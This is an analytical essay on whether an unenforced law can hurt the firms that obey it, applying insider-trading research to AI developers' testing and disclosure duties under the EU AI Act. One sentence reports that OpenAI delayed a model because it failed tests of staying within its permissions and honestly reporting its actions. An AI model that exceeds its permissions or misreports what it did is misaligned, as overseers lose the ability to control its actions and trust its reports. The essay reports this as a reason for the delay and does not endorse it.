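With no law, each firm does better by skipping the precaution, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival isn't. Both therefore skip the precaution and get 1, although each would get 3 if both took it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law with an expected penalty of more than 1 solves it, because each firm then does better by obeying, whatever the other does.

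Now suppose lawmakers pass the law but nobody enforces it, and firm A obeys anyway. Firm B ignores the law and gets 4. Firm A gets 0, less than the 1 it got without the law.

This result follows if the law is meant to solve a prisoner's dilemma and some firms obey it without enforcement while others don't. Bhattacharya and Daouk suggest that people might obey out of conscience, because their peers would disapprove of a breach, or because even a small chance of punishment frightens them.

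The law is worse for firm A, but not necessarily for everyone. In this example the two firms' combined payoff rises from 2 to 4, and the table leaves out customers and the public. Bhattacharya and Daouk acknowledge that the general argument doesn't show whether society as a whole loses.

### How a ban could make insider trading worse

For insider trading, they built a model in which companies lose too. Share dealers can't tell insiders from ordinary traders, so they protect themselves by offering less for shares. Companies then get less for the new shares they sell. In the model, a share turns out to be worth either €1 more or €1 less than expected, and the discount is

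- (2q − 1) · γ/(1 + γ) if there is no ban
- fγ/(1 + fγ) if there is a ban that nobody enforces

Here γ is the number of insiders per ordinary trader, q is the chance that an insider's tip is right, and f is the share of insiders who ignore the ban. If there is one insider for every four ordinary traders and tips are right 60% of the time, the discount is 4 cents without a ban and 11 cents with a ban that half the insiders ignore.

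The discount rises because the remaining insiders are better informed. Without a ban, perfect information costs each insider more than they would earn from it. Under an unenforced ban, the insiders who still trade find it worth buying, so q drops out of the second formula. With these invented figures, the ban does harm if more than a sixth of insiders ignore it.

This depends on the debatable assumption that the remaining insiders trade two shares each instead of one. Without that change, they would have no reason to buy better information. They would plausibly trade more once their competitors had left the market, but the model doesn't derive this.

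### What happened to the cost of equity

Bhattacharya and Daouk tested the model on their earlier data from 55 stock markets. When emerging markets banned insider trading but didn't enforce the ban, the cost of equity rose by about 2.7 percentage points a month. It didn't change significantly in developed countries. The researchers expected this difference because they thought more insiders would ignore an unenforced ban in emerging markets.

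Countries might ban insider trading because their cost of equity is already rising, which would make the ban look harmful. To account for this reverse causation, the researchers jointly estimated three equations for the cost of equity, whether a country had a ban, and whether it enforced the ban. The last two equations included the previous month's cost of equity and measures of corruption, law and order, and bureaucratic quality. A high cost of equity didn't predict a ban, and it made enforcement slightly less likely. This makes reverse causation less plausible, but some other change in a country could still have led to both the ban and the higher cost.

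The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. A rise of 2.7 points a month is more than 30 points a year, in markets where shares returned less than 1% a month on average. In two simpler tests, the rise was 1.0 and 2.1 points a month. The researchers also inferred the cost of equity from actual share returns. If investors welcomed a ban and share prices rose, the resulting returns could look like a higher cost of equity.

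A test of liquidity avoids that problem. After an unenforced ban, the proportion of days on which share prices didn't move rose by more than 2 percentage points, a sign that trading had become harder. This also happened in developed countries, so they may not have escaped the harm entirely. By contrast, *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* links stricter insider trading laws to more accurate share prices and greater liquidity. The two findings are compatible because strict laws can also be enforced ones.

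### Why pollution is different

Bhattacharya and Daouk say their result doesn't apply to pollution laws. Insider trading hurts others but also protects the trader from losing money to other insiders, whereas a factory's smoke hurts its neighbours without protecting the factory from other smoke. If half the factories obey an unenforced law, the others have no reason to pollute more, so the air is cleaner than before.

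A factory owner who obeys a pollution rule may still lose out, because a rival that doesn't buy filters can charge less. Pollution and insider trading therefore differ more clearly in how obedience affects the public than in how it affects the obedient firm. For an AI duty, it helps to ask whether developers would be better off if they all obeyed, and whether one developer's obedience makes its rivals behave worse.

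The argument clearly doesn't apply to some of the AI Act's duties. A developer that notifies the Commission of a large model gives its rivals almost no advantage, and good security mainly protects the developer that pays for it. The argument is more likely to apply to testing before release and disclosing training data.

### Testing in a race

A developer that tests a model for longer launches it later and loses sales. Its rival gains the customers who won't wait, and perhaps a reputation for having the best model. These delays matter because competing releases come so close together. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their leading models within hours of each other, according to Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*

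If every developer tested for an extra month, none would fall behind and all would probably have fewer accidents. Testing therefore resembles the prisoner's dilemma in the table, at least when it is thorough enough to delay a release.

Anthropic describes its position in much the same way. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, it calls safety a "collective action problem" and argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

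The policy now ties some of Anthropic's promises to what its rivals do. If no rival is close to building a highly capable model, the company will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also delay if all the rivals that are close have strong protections that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. If just one rival adopts a better precaution, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

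This is evidence that a leading developer thinks it could lose by being careful alone. But the argument also gives Anthropic an excuse for promising less, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons had come at "reasonable costs", but it expected much stronger safeguards to be hard for one company to adopt alone. The prisoner's dilemma may therefore apply only to the most demanding precautions.

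It is also unclear whether the public would lose if only one developer tested thoroughly. A careless rival might win more users and more money for its next model, as Anthropic fears. But the rival would be under less pressure to hurry once its competitor slowed down, and might test for longer itself. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

### Disclosure and lawsuits

A developer that describes its training data precisely can give copyright holders evidence against it. In September 2025, the writers Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple over pirated books. Apple had written in a research paper that it trained its OpenELM models on RedPajama, a public dataset. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025), the platform that hosted RedPajama had noted that the dataset contained Books3, a collection of pirated books.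 According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With AI Copyright Lawsuit Filed by ‘Lady Emily’ Author*, a later suit, the third against Apple within months, also relied on datasets that the company had acknowledged using.

A detailed summary could expose a developer to expensive copyright claims. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. If a detailed summary raised the chance of such a settlement by just two percentage points, it would cost a developer $30 million on average. That is more than the €15 million expected penalty in the invented example, so even a credible fine might not persuade the developer to be precise. Withholding detail gives a developer only limited protection, though, because copyright holders have already filed dozens of suits against AI companies, and courts can order those companies to hand over evidence.

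A rival that stays silent about its training data attracts less attention from claimants and may learn something about the disclosing developer's data, though how much is disputed. The judge in xAI's case against California's disclosure law found xAI's trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Open Future argues that complete summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets because developers all use much the same data.

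Disclosure doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma well. If every developer published a detailed summary, copyright holders would benefit, but the developers might face more lawsuits than if none did. One developer's honesty also gives the others no reason to use more pirated books. An unenforced disclosure duty can therefore hurt the developer that obeys it, but the public still learns more than without the duty.

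No leading developer is known to have put itself in that position during the first seven months of the EU duty. The small developers that published early had little to hide, and the large developers' California summaries were too vague to expose them to much risk.

### Can careful developers come out ahead?

A developer that obeys a safety duty may gain customers, staff or investors that make up for some of what it loses. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and behaviour. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors evidently didn't panic, but this is one price movement in a share that had traded for less than two weeks, and rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in codebreaking had also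 spread that weekend. No law required the delay, and the company might extend it in January.

OpenAI had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier because the model did badly on tests of whether it stayed within its permissions and honestly reported what it had done. *国庆黄金周AI巨头动态* (梁卡尔, 2026) reports that some bank analysts thought the delay made commercial sense for a company with many large corporate and government customers. OpenAI released a cheaper model in the meantime, and Anthropic responded with a faster and cheaper one. Neither case shows how many customers a delay gains or loses.

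Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect "sometimes" among customers. But he also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, so by his account these benefits don't always make up for the commercial losses.

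Careful developers may also influence the rules. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own first policy in 2023, and that the ideas behind these policies helped shape California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. If a law later requires what a developer already does, its rivals have to catch up. The policies and the laws do resemble each other, but Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for that, and governments were pressing all the leading companies for safety promises at the time.

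### A standard that others can cite

Critics can cite a duty before any regulator can enforce it. In December 2025, Open Future cited the AI Act in criticizing OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and noted that all three had also accepted the disclosure duty by signing the Code of Practice. The criticism had no quick effect, though it may have added to later pressure.

Employees can use a written standard too. Anthropic lets its staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. But employees can rely on a standard only if it stays the same. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled that before Anthropic rewrote the policy, its employees had said more than a dozen times that it tied the company "to a mast". A company can't rewrite a law, so an unenforced duty may be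 a better standard than a voluntary promise. Whether employees have used the AI Act to win an argument about testing is unknown.

### Does a short gap do less harm?

The gap between a law and its enforcement was much longer in many of the countries that Bhattacharya and Daouk studied than in the EU. Nigeria banned insider trading in 1979 and the Philippines in 1982, and neither had prosecuted anyone by the end of 1998. The EU's gap lasted one year, and developers knew when it would end.

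The researchers assumed that people expect enforcement soon after a law passes and gradually stop expecting it over the following years. They estimated that an unenforced ban in an emerging market raised the cost of equity by about 1.1 percentage points a month in its first full year, and by 2.7 points once nobody expected enforcement. This fits the idea that a short gap before enforcement does less harm, but much of the pattern comes from the assumption.

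Anthropic released at least eight models during the EU's year-long gap. A developer releasing as often, but testing each model for an extra week, would have lost time with every release. If it lost its lead as a result, it might not regain that lead when enforcement began.

### Law as a statement of norms

Some people follow a law simply because it shows them what others expect. If enough firms do so, a law can improve behaviour without any penalty. Bhattacharya and Daouk found some support for this when they compared countries by corruption instead of by wealth. An unenforced ban on insider trading lowered the cost of equity in less corrupt countries and raised it in more corrupt ones.

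Respect for the law is one explanation, but investors in less corrupt countries may also have been more confident that prosecutions would follow. When the researchers used a country's level of trust instead of corruption, which is closer to measuring a norm, they found no significant effect. However, their trust figures came from a single year, which made an effect harder to detect.

A norm may be weaker among a handful of competing developers than among thousands of investors, because each developer can watch what its few rivals do. When none of the leading developers published a summary in the autumn of 2025, any of them could have concluded that waiting was normal. But a norm could equally be easier to establish in a small group, because if one or two developers obeyed openly, the others would stand out.
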